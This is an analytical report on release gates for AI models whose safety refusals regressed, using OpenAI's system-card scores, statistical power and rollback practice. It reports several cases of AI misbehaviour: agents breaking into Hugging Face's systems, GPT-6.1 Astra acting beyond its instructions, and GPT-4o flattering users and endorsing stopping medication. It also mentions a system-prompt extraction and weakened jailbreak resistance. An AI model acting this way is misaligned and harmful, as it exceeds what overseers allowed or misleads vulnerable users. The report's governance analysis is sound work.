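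The two results can both be correct. The simulated users were adversarial and the test cases were deliberately hard, unlike most real conversations. Filters that OpenAI leaves out of its main offline tests probably also protected live users, and they could have hidden a decline in the model itself. The live test may also have been too small to find the problem.

### Can a small live test overrule an offline result?

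Suppose the baseline gives a harmful response about self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the candidate in 3. These rates are invented, but the tripling matches OpenAI's simulations. A live test with 10,000 conversations per model would produce, on average, one harmful response from the baseline and three from the candidate. About 22% of the time, the candidate would give no more harmful responses than the baseline, and the increase would be statistically significant only about 4% of the time.

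The developer would need about 78,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the tripling. ChatGPT could supply that many quickly, so a live test can be large enough. But OpenAI did not publish the size or length of its test, so "no increase" could mean that there was none or that the test was too small to detect one.

| Conversations per model | Harmful responses from each model | Largest increase the result leaves possible |
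|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 78-fold |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.7-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.3-fold |

The right-hand column gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In each row, the two models produced the same number of harmful responses, but only the last row gives much reassurance.

Grader errors make the problem worse. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable conversations, it will raise about 78 false alarms per model in 78,000 conversations. The developer would then compare about 86 flagged conversations with 102, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

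A better method is to examine only the conversations in which self-harm comes up. If those are 1 in 200 conversations, the harmful rates among them are 2% and 6%, and about 380 per model are enough to detect the difference, which is few enough for people to read. The developer must still search roughly 75,000 conversations per model to find them, and the search may miss users who only hint at self-harm.

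A live test large enough to settle the question would also give users about 24 harmful responses instead of 8 in the 78,000 conversations with the candidate. That is hard to justify when the users are at risk of suicide and offline evidence already suggests that the candidate is worse. The developer could first have the candidate answer past conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, so that no users receive its responses.

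A live test should override an offline regression only if the developer decided beforehand how large an increase in harmful responses the test had to rule out, and the test did so. The developer should also grade the model's responses before any filter removes them. For self-harm and child safety, the block should stay in place even if a small live test finds no problem.

### Hold or release while the inquiry runs

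If the developer holds the candidate while it investigates, people go without the new model's improvements. If it releases the candidate and the drop is real, people receive more harmful responses during the investigation. In a category with 50,000 disallowed requests a month, a one-point drop would add about 230 harmful responses in two weeks.

Holding a model back also delays its improvements, including those in safety. A rule that held every model with an unexplained drop would have delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reports made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, including on difficult medical questions. Its score on eating disorders among teenagers also rose from 0.635 to 0.808, though OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in its teen tests.

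Whether the developer holds the release while it investigates a drop should depend on the category of request. Holding is the better choice for sexual content involving minors, grooming and self-harm. For gore or profanity, the developer can release the model during the investigation, as long as it sets a deadline after which it will treat an unexplained drop as real. Without a deadline, the investigation can last until the next model replaces this one.

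OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that, for some dangerous capabilities, the company has treated models as crossing the capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same approach to refusals would treat a possible regression as real until the data ruled it out. OpenAI interprets its refusal results more leniently. It recorded a regression for GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors but described the model as comparable to its predecessor because the drop was not statistically significant.

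A hold also needs a condition for ending it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a cybersecurity hold. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, once those requirements were in place. After a drop in refusals, the hold might end when the model scores within the limit on prompts the training team has never seen.

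### Who decides, and what they should write down

OpenAI has published the most about who makes these decisions, but mainly for severe risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, as it did when it judged the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna sufficient for release. The Edge Singapore reported that under the framework's first version, the board could reverse a decision by chief executive Sam Altman and his team.

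The more recent descriptions are looser. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a safety committee of the board. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so these roles could change again.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, but not self-harm or child safety. None of these documents says who at OpenAI may release a model despite a lower refusal score, or whether a drop of a given size must go to the advisory group.

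An override is a decision to release a model that failed the gate. The people who trained the model or promised its launch date shouldn't make that decision, because they have the most to gain from it. For the most serious categories, a developer could require both its head of child safety and a senior executive to approve the release.

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. It should include the exact versions of both models, the test, the grader and the policy, along with the score, the limit and the cause the investigation found. It should also name the people who approved the release and list any objections.

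The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Other developers could usefully copy this requirement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a condition could have been a specific rate of harmful responses about self-harm in real use. In its public card, OpenAI promises monitoring but names no rate that would lead it to act.

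### The temptation to change the test

A common objection to hard blocks is that they give teams a reason to change the test instead of the model. A team under pressure can discard failed prompts as bad items, loosen the grader or, in NVIDIA's format, change one word in the policy. In the invented policy above, moving hate from "supporting" to "advisory" would change the verdict to GO with the same model and scores, as long as the missing grooming test then passed.

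The objection is serious because outsiders can't easily tell good reasons for changing a test from bad ones. The prompts behind GPT-5.5's low score on hate were unsuitable. OpenAI has also retired prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. In August, OpenAI described its jailbreak results, including any regressions, as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. That may be accurate, but it is inconsistent for a developer to use a test to block releases while treating its regressions as provisional.

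A developer can make tampering harder by locking the policy file before testing starts and applying later changes only to the next candidate. If a test item is faulty, the developer should correct it for both models and keep the original scores. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it updated several alignment tests after GPT-6 Astra's release. It reran Astra on the new versions, added the results to an appendix and noted the change in the main text.

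Outside evaluators could also notice a suspicious change. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four research organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they may never examine a refusal score. thezvi also considers the access narrower than Altman had promised.

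If every gate were advisory, teams would have no reason to tamper with the test, but they could also ignore the result. A hard block with a formal override is better because a team with a good case for release can argue it openly, and the failed score stays on the record.

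## What have developers done when refusals fell?

OpenAI has released several models whose safety scores had fallen, usually with an explanation and a promise to improve. Its record is the easiest to follow because many of its system cards include a separate score for sexual content involving minors. But OpenAI publishes these cards for models it releases, so a candidate blocked from release might never get one, and one that was fixed before launch would appear with its score after the fix. OpenAI may therefore have been stricter than the published record suggests.

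### GPT-5.1 Thinking

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 as the successor to GPT-5 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the not_unsafe score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.953 for the old model to 0.901 for the new one, the largest fall in any category of disallowed content. The share of unsafe responses therefore more than doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%.

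| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | −6.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | −5.2 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | −4.4 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.979 | 0.950 | −2.9 |

Of the 13 scores in OpenAI's full table, ten fell, two rose and one stayed the same. If each of the 12 that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more would have fallen only about 2% of the time. This check is rough because the categories aren't independent, but it suggests a slight general weakening. However, the mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684, a bigger change than any of the falls.

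OpenAI called the two models' overall safety comparable. It acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, and said it was working to improve them. It didn't mention the score for minors, which had fallen further. It may have meant to include that score under disallowed sexual content, since the general score for sexual content had fallen by only 1.1 points. OpenAI didn't say whether any of these changes were statistically significant.

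GPT-5.1 Instant, released the same day, scored 0.957 on sexual content involving minors, close to the 0.961 scored by the October version of GPT-5 Instant. Its score on emotional reliance fell more, from 0.986 to 0.945. OpenAI's live test also suggested this decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and noted that it still did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant. That is a weak defence, since the August version was no longer the latest one. If OpenAI found a problem in further measurements after launch, it could send sensitive conversations to a safer model, which would protect those users without withdrawing the update.

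### Three falls in a row

OpenAI's Instant models answer most everyday questions in ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 4 May 2026, it published the model's scores alongside those of three earlier Instant models on the same benchmark.

| Model | Sexual content involving minors | Change in points | Sexual content | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.924 | | 0.932 | |
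| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.908 | −1.6 | 0.940 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.845 | −6.3 | 0.857 | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.810 | −3.5 | 0.806 | −5.1 |

Over the whole series, the share of unsafe responses about minors rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI tested only the last step for significance and found that the 3.5-point fall could be due to chance.

The biggest fall came with GPT-5.3 Instant, on sexual content involving minors, but that category was not among the eight in the model's own card, which OpenAI published in March. OpenAI did acknowledge that the score for disallowed sexual content had fallen from 0.926 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.866. It also acknowledged falls on self-harm, from 0.923 to 0.895 on the standard test and from 0.920 to 0.911 in simulated conversations. The scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour fell further than those for self-harm, from 0.852 to 0.781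 and from 0.965 to 0.926, but OpenAI described both falls as having "low statistical significance".

OpenAI described falls more leniently in May than in March. In March it called a 0.9-point fall on self-harm a regression. In May it called GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor on sexual content involving minors, despite a 3.5-point fall. By then it was relying on the McNemar test, under which the difference was not significant.

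OpenAI did not mark the 3.5-point fall as significant, so the category probably contained fewer than 400 prompts, unless GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant got different verdicts on more than one prompt in ten. If they differed on exactly one in ten of 400 prompts, a 3.5-point fall would mean that about 27 responses became unsafe and 13 became safe. That gives a p-value of about 0.04, and OpenAI would have had to mark the fall as significant.

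A comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant would have been more informative. On just 100 prompts, its score implies about 8 failures and GPT-5.5 Instant's implies 19. If 15 responses had become unsafe and 4 had become safe, the p-value would be about 0.02. OpenAI had both models' scores in the same table, so it could have run this test without collecting any new data. (Each update might still have been a reasonable release on its own evidence. The point is that the evidence across the series was stronger than the evidence for its last step.)

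The two sexual categories fell together at both of the last two steps and usually moved together in later versions. This suggests that the models became more permissive about sexual writing in general and that some of this permissiveness carried over to requests involving minors, though OpenAI has not confirmed that explanation. It is less likely that OpenAI weakened a specific protection for children.

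### The recovery in May and the drop in June

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant later in May and again on 24 June, then replaced it on 6 August with GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers and GPT-5.6 Luna for users of the free and cheapest plans. The August card includes all of these versions.

| Version | Sexual content involving minors | Sexual content | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.812 |
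| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.604 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | 0.970 | 0.827 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.865 |

OpenAI rescored GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, so their scores differ from those in the May card. But the gap between the two models is similar, at 4.3 points in August and 3.5 in May.

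The May update raised the score for minors by 16.2 points, and the share of unsafe responses fell from 17.1% to 0.9%. Press coverage of the update does not explain these changes. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI said in its release notes that answers were easier to read, more natural in conversation and less often too long or crowded with bullet points.

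The pattern of the gains suggests that OpenAI also set out to fix regressions it had been willing to release, and did so within a month. The three largest gains were in gore, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content. Gore and sexual content were the two categories in which OpenAI had found significant regressions at the beginning of May. The model's scores for teenage users also rose, from 0.888 to 0.958 on sexual content and from 0.789 to 0.865 on gore.

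Part of the gain may have come from OpenAI training the model on conversations like those in the test, in which case the improvement might not extend to different requests. Part may also have come from the model refusing more questions about sex in general, including legitimate ones, which wouldn't show up in a table of disallowed content.

Some of the gain disappeared in June, when the score for minors fell to 0.939 and unsafe responses rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) lists better recognition of the user's goals, better use of context over several turns, closer adherence to complex instructions, and improved shopping and local results, but no safety change. Following instructions more closely may have led the model to follow more harmful ones, or May's near-perfect score may have been partly luck, but both explanations are guesses.

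The June update also handled self-harm much better, especially in simulated conversations. Blocking it to protect children from one harm would have delayed better protection against self-harm, including for teenagers in distress. Ideally, OpenAI would have kept this improvement and fixed the drop in refusals before release, although it may not have known how to do that quickly.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update and found no significant difference on sexual content involving minors, where Sol scored 1.7 points lower. Sol scored 6.9 points lower than the May update, with unsafe responses rising from 0.9% to 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that reached free users, scored 0.966, higher than both Sol and the model Luna replaced.

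### Two invented rules, applied to these scores

OpenAI hasn't published a threshold for this category. The table below applies two invented thresholds, a maximum drop of two points from the previous version and a minimum score of 0.90. The first three rows use scores from the May card and the rest use the August card, so that each comparison is between scores from the same card.

| Version | Score | Change in points | Maximum drop of 2 points | Floor of 0.90 |
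|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.908 | −1.6 | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.845 | −6.3 | Block | Block |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.810 | −3.5 | Block | Block |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | +16.2 | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | −5.2 | **Block** | **Pass** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.922 | −1.7 | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.966 | +2.7 | Pass | Pass |

Both rules would have blocked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They give different results only for the June update, which was well above the floor but far below the version it replaced.

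The same disagreement occurs among OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-5.1 Thinking fell by 5.2 points but cleared the floor by a tenth of a point. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the score for sexual content involving minors fell 2.5 points, from 0.966 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.941, which is still well above the 0.90 floor. In all three cases, the floor would have allowed a good score to become a mediocre one.

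This replay makes GPT-5.6 Sol look better than it should, however, because it assumes that OpenAI released the June update anyway. If OpenAI had followed the maximum-drop rule, the May update would still have been in use in August, and both new models would have had to score within two points of its 0.991. GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen short by 4.9 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by half a point, so May's high score would have kept every later version in the table out of ChatGPT.

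Whether that would have been right depends on how many prompts were in the test. With 100 prompts, the June fall would be from one failure to six, which chance could explain. With 400, it would be from about four failures to 24, which chance almost certainly couldn't explain. A developer in OpenAI's position could have run both versions on several hundred new prompts to find out whether the fall was due to chance. Until then, it would have been better to hold the June update, because the May version had shown that a much higher score was possible.

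Small samples are a problem for the floor too. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.922 came from 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.96. Even with 400 prompts, the lower end would be just under 0.90. A gate that required the lower end to be above the floor would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol in either case.

The scores also don't measure what users encountered, because the prompts were deliberately hard and the tests left out ChatGPT's filters. GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.810 doesn't mean that it mishandled 19% of all requests for sexual content involving minors. Its failures could include explicit material or be mostly borderline passages in fiction. These limits matter more for the floor than for the maximum drop, since 0.90 may be easier or harder to reach on one set of hard prompts than on another. A drop between two models on the same prompts is still a warning, even if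 nobody knows what the absolute score means.

### OpenAI's reasons for releasing the models

When scores for sexual content fell, OpenAI pointed to protections outside the model. In March, it wrote that ChatGPT had system-level safeguards intended to reduce the problem. In May, it described an additional mitigation meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and tighter restrictions for people it believed were under 18. It gave the same explanation in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol regressed significantly on sexual content.

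GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe responses to 19.4% of the prompts about sexual content, up from 14.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant. A new filter could plausibly make up for this increase, since catching just over a quarter of the unsafe responses would bring the rate back to its old level. But if the same filter already protected users of GPT-5.3 Instant, and it caught the same share of both models' unsafe responses, users would still receive about 36% more of them than before. OpenAI didn't make clear whether the filter was new in May, and it gave no figure for how much the filter caught.

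These safeguards are a weaker answer to the falling scores on sexual content about minors. A filter aimed at graphic erotic content would probably catch the most explicit material about children, but it could miss text that sexualises a child without being graphic. The age restrictions protect teenagers from unsuitable material but do nothing when an adult asks for sexual content about a child. OpenAI surely has other protections against this, and *Deployment safety*, its index of system cards, includes a card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images. But when OpenAI discussed the falling text scores, it offered only the filter and the age restrictions, and only as safeguards for sexual content in general.

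The argument is also in tension with OpenAI's reason for testing models without safeguards, which is to ensure that their own behaviour meets its safety bar. A filter can't help a model that falls below the bar if the bar applies to the model alone. If the bar applies to the whole product, a filter can help, but the offline test then covers only part of what matters. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing scores for the model and for the whole product, with a limit for each.

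OpenAI used live tests to respond to regressions on self-harm, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported no live test results for sexual content involving minors, where scores fell from 0.924 to 0.810. The live tests described in the March, May and August cards covered self-harm, and those in May and August also covered mental health and emotional reliance. They therefore provide no evidence about the drop in scores for sexual content involving minors.

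OpenAI also promised that later models would do better. After GPT-5.3 Instant, it wrote that its lessons on sexual content would "inform any future releases". The next Instant model scored significantly lower on sexual content, before the May update raised the score to 0.989. OpenAI seems to have had more success keeping the promises it made with GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.966 on sexual content involving minors, compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking's original 0.901, although the tests may have changed in between.

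OpenAI's strongest defence is probably that the model was better overall, though it hasn't made this argument explicitly. GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer factual errors than its predecessor, especially in medicine, law and finance. If bad medical advice reaches far more people than abusive sexual content does, releasing the model could reduce total harm. This argument is strong for gore but much less persuasive for sexual content involving minors, because that harm falls on people who gain nothing from the better medical answers, and OpenAI could fix the weakness in weeks.

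### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Luna's score on sexual content involving minors dropped, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI's other published scores show how differently results can change across categories within one release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests, safe responses | 0.946 | 0.985 | +3.9 |
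| Dual-use biology requests, safe responses | 0.926 | 0.962 | +3.6 |
| Benign biology requests, not refused | 0.989 | 0.958 | −3.1 |
| Cybersecurity chats, safe responses | 0.986 | 0.951 | −3.5 |

GPT-6 Luna became more cautious about biology and refused legitimate questions about it more often, but its rate of unsafe responses in cybersecurity chats rose from 1.4% to 4.9%. GPT-6 Sol's rate in those chats rose from 1.7% to 4.3%. OpenAI called the regressions modest and described refusal as one of several safeguards.

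That reply is partly convincing for cybersecurity. OpenAI monitors accounts for signs of misuse and can restrict or ban users who repeatedly seek help with attacks. Many cybersecurity requests are also legitimate, so a stricter model would hinder people who defend networks. But an attacker may need only one good answer, so a safeguard that responds to repeated attempts could act too late.

OpenAI replaced these versions too, updating both models on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts and for users under 18. OpenAI also lists an update to Luna dated 29 October, which makes three versions of GPT-6 Luna in less than six weeks. At that pace, a developer that compared each version only with the previous one could accumulate several small regressions before it had investigated the first.

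### Falls at other developers

Google similarly released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 with reported regressions of 4.1% on text safety and 9.6% on image-to-text safety. These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they don't show how often the model gave unsafe answers, or in which harm categories. Google later released Gemini 3.8 Flash despite its decline in multilingual safety.

Google defended that release by arguing that the apparent failures were mostly false positives or minor, whereas OpenAI largely accepted that its models had become weaker on sexual content and relied on filters to limit the harm. Google's argument would be stronger than OpenAI's if outsiders could check it, because a false positive needs no filter. But they can't check it, because they have neither the reviewed responses nor a count by category.

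Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 is much easier to defend than the release of GPT-5.5 Instant, because Claude scored lower on harmful requests only in the API, and its child-safety score there was still almost perfect.

### A release that OpenAI did stop

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model had sometimes done things its instructions didn't permit. This was a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't act as its developer intended. A model could pass every refusal test and still fail in this way, for example by changing files that nobody had asked it to touch.

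OpenAI had already tightened its rules for this kind of behaviour after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before its staff could use them widely as coding agents, added a period of restricted internal use, and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. Its cards describe no comparable sequence of steps for sexual content involving minors.

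OpenAI may have treated the two failures differently because they can do different kinds of damage. An agent with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could harm outsiders by itself, and an output filter built to catch disallowed text might miss it. When a chatbot refuses less often, someone still has to make the harmful request, and OpenAI can try to block the response. The recent break-in and the public attention that followed probably also made OpenAI more cautious about releasing another powerful agent.

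The refusal scores are still just as important. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5.5 Instant that scored 0.991 on sexual content involving minors, so it would have given up little by keeping an older version in use for a few more weeks, compared with shelving a flagship model. The two decisions also differ in how easily outsiders can judge them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the falling refusal scores itself, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's failure became public because a newspaper reported it.

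OpenAI did not abandon the whole GPT-6.1 generation. Its index of system cards includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI released the next Astra model on 17 November, the day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In thezvi's reading, OpenAI released that model without fully restoring its lost resistance to jailbreaks.

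## When is a deployed model rolled back, and how is it done?

Once people are using a model, its developer can roll it back to an earlier version or fix forward, which means repairing the new version. OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT models at least twice in 2025. The better-documented case involved a model that flattered users. The other was closer to a loss of refusals, but OpenAI described it in only one sentence.

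### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI wanted the April update to make GPT-4o's personality feel more intuitive. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live test seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, but had no release test for it. It released the update based on the positive results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

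The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. It was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists user-reported examples, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

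Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users came first, according to The Decoder (2025), and paying users followed on Tuesday. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API did not need a rollback because the update had reached only ChatGPT, as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted at the time.

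OpenAI fully reversed its sycophantic GPT‑4o update about five days after first releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a quick rollback left a very large number of people exposed to the update.

Part of the fault may have been in ChatGPT's old system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both the old and new versions. By his account, the old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. But OpenAI didn't stop at the new prompt, because it also blamed its training rewards. Once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and a prompt can't undo it. The former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin made this point during the episode,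 as The Decoder reported.

If an update has made a model more willing to write sexual content about minors, a firmer instruction to refuse may reduce the number of failures, but the developer would have to rerun the whole test to find out by how much.

OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when metrics are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These promises cover releases, but OpenAI did not add a rule for when or how quickly it would withdraw a bad update.

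Georgetown Law's brief, whose contributors include former chief technologists of two US consumer regulators, lists other gaps. OpenAI did not disclose who authorised the release, what score the update needed to pass, how it tested the fix, or how it told affected users that they had been talking to a faulty model. The last omission could be serious for someone who had stopped taking medication at the model's encouragement, because rolling back a model does not correct advice it has already given.

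### A rollback that began with monitoring

Flattery is easy for users to notice, and they posted many examples of it on social media. Users would complain far less if a model refused fewer harmful requests, so a developer needs its own monitoring to detect that change.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected "an increase in content flags". The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's responses.

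This is the closest published case to a refusal rollback, but OpenAI did not say which kinds of content were flagged, how large the increase was, or whether the flags were on users' requests or the model's answers. If the new answers were longer, a classifier would have had more text to flag even if the model was no less safe. OpenAI withdrew the version anyway, which was sensible, since the only benefit lost was a better response length.

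The decision also fits OpenAI's later release of GPT-5.6 Sol after a reassuring live test. In both cases, evidence from real use seems to have mattered most.

Live monitoring doesn't always show why the number of flags has risen. The news may have changed, a new group of users may have arrived, or word may have spread that the model will answer something it used to refuse. A developer can separate most of these causes by leaving a small share of users on the old version for a while, for comparison.

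Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and leaves 1% of them on the old version. The classifier flags 20 of those 100,000 conversations and 3,960 of the 9.9 million on the new version, which is twice the rate. If the two versions were equally safe, the old one would get about 40 flags on average, and the chance of it getting 20 or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000. One day's data is therefore enough to justify action, provided that the developer assigned users at random and the classifier treats both versions alike. Leaving some conversations on the old version also keeps it running.

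### What a rollback needs

A rollback needs an earlier version that is ready to run, a way to send users to it, and someone with the authority to give the order.

The first requirement covers more than the weights, because a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, filters and settings. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, also lowered the longer "Extended" setting. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Reasoning helps OpenAI's models follow safety policies, so restoring an old model with the wrong settings may not bring back its old refusals.

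Product changes released alongside a model update can also complicate a rollback. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, it removed the model's access to canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code. Anyone reversing that update would have had to decide whether to restore canvas too. Releasing models and features separately would make either one easier to reverse.

A company that retires old models quickly has fewer versions to roll back to. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, eight days after it released GPT-5.3 Instant, although GPT-5.1 Instant scored better in tests on sexual content involving minors than either of the next two versions. OpenAI often keeps a model in the API after removing it from ChatGPT, as it did with GPT-4o, which probably makes the model easier to bring back. OpenAI would still need enough computing capacity to serve ChatGPT's users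 with it.

A developer can simply route new conversations to the restored model. Existing conversations are harder to handle because the restored model will read what the faulty model wrote. If a conversation contains disallowed content, the restored model may produce more of it. The developer could close the conversations that its classifier has flagged, or remove the harmful responses from what the restored model reads.

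A company should name in advance the person who will order a rollback, and that person should be reachable on nights and weekends. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback uses "we" throughout, so it is not clear who made the decision.

### Smaller measures

A rollback takes away everything that the update improved. Developers have several narrower options, and some of them are faster.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
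|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Changes the model's standing instructions | The trained behaviour remains |
| Stricter filter | Blocks more requests or responses | Blocks some legitimate ones and misses subtle harm |
| Rerouting | Sends some conversations to a safer model | Fails when the system doesn't recognise the conversation |
| Suspending a feature | Removes the feature that causes the harm | People with legitimate uses lose it too |
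| Fix forward | Replaces the model with a repaired version | Takes time, and the repair may have faults of its own |

OpenAI combined two of these measures in 2025. It used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, from its ordinary chat model to a reasoning model. Meanwhile, it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to train a better version of GPT-5 Instant, which it released on 3 October. OpenAI estimated that this work reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It said the new version handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, so the router began sending them to the new version instead.

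That repair came seven weeks after the August version OpenAI compared it with. A seven-week wait may be tolerable if the previous model was no safer, since rolling back would not help. It is much harder to defend when an update has just caused the problem and the previous version is known to be safer.

For CSAM, OpenAI also uses classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, along with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. A developer can tighten such a classifier within hours if it accepts more false alarms. Lists of known images are less useful against a regression in a text model, because the model writes new text each time.

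In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready. According to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans Teen Access to AI Bot Characters*, the company said the pause would start "in the coming weeks" and would also cover people who claimed to be adults but whom its software judged to be teenagers. Teenagers could still use the main Meta AI assistant. The delay of weeks suggests that Meta did not treat this as an emergency, and a child-safety rule would need a faster response.

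For a serious regression, the best approach is probably the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, a quick patch followed by a rollback. The patch limits the harm during the day or so that the rollback takes. A patch alone is enough only if the developer reruns the failed test and the patched model passes.

### Failures that affected children

Two incidents show why it matters where the fault lies. In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o rollback, TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write graphic erotic content for accounts registered to minors, and sometimes encouraged them to ask for more. Villpress' *OpenAI Addresses Bug Allowing Minors to Generate Explicit Content in ChatGPT* summarises the tests. OpenAI confirmed the problem, called it a bug, and said it was deploying a fix.

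The accounts listed the users' ages, so OpenAI hadn't mistaken teenagers for adults. Either the model ignored the limits for minors or the product failed to apply them. A rollback might have helped if the model was at fault, but if the product was, an older model could have behaved just as badly in it. OpenAI didn't explain the cause in its statement, and a response team would have to run both models under both configurations to find it.

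The other incident involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In early January 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of women and children from real photographs. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

By 9 January, X had limited the feature to paying subscribers. Critics called this insulting and ineffective, and the technology site TechSpot pointed out that non-paying users could still make images in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on its network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that this restriction covered paying users too, and that X was blocking some image generation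 by location.

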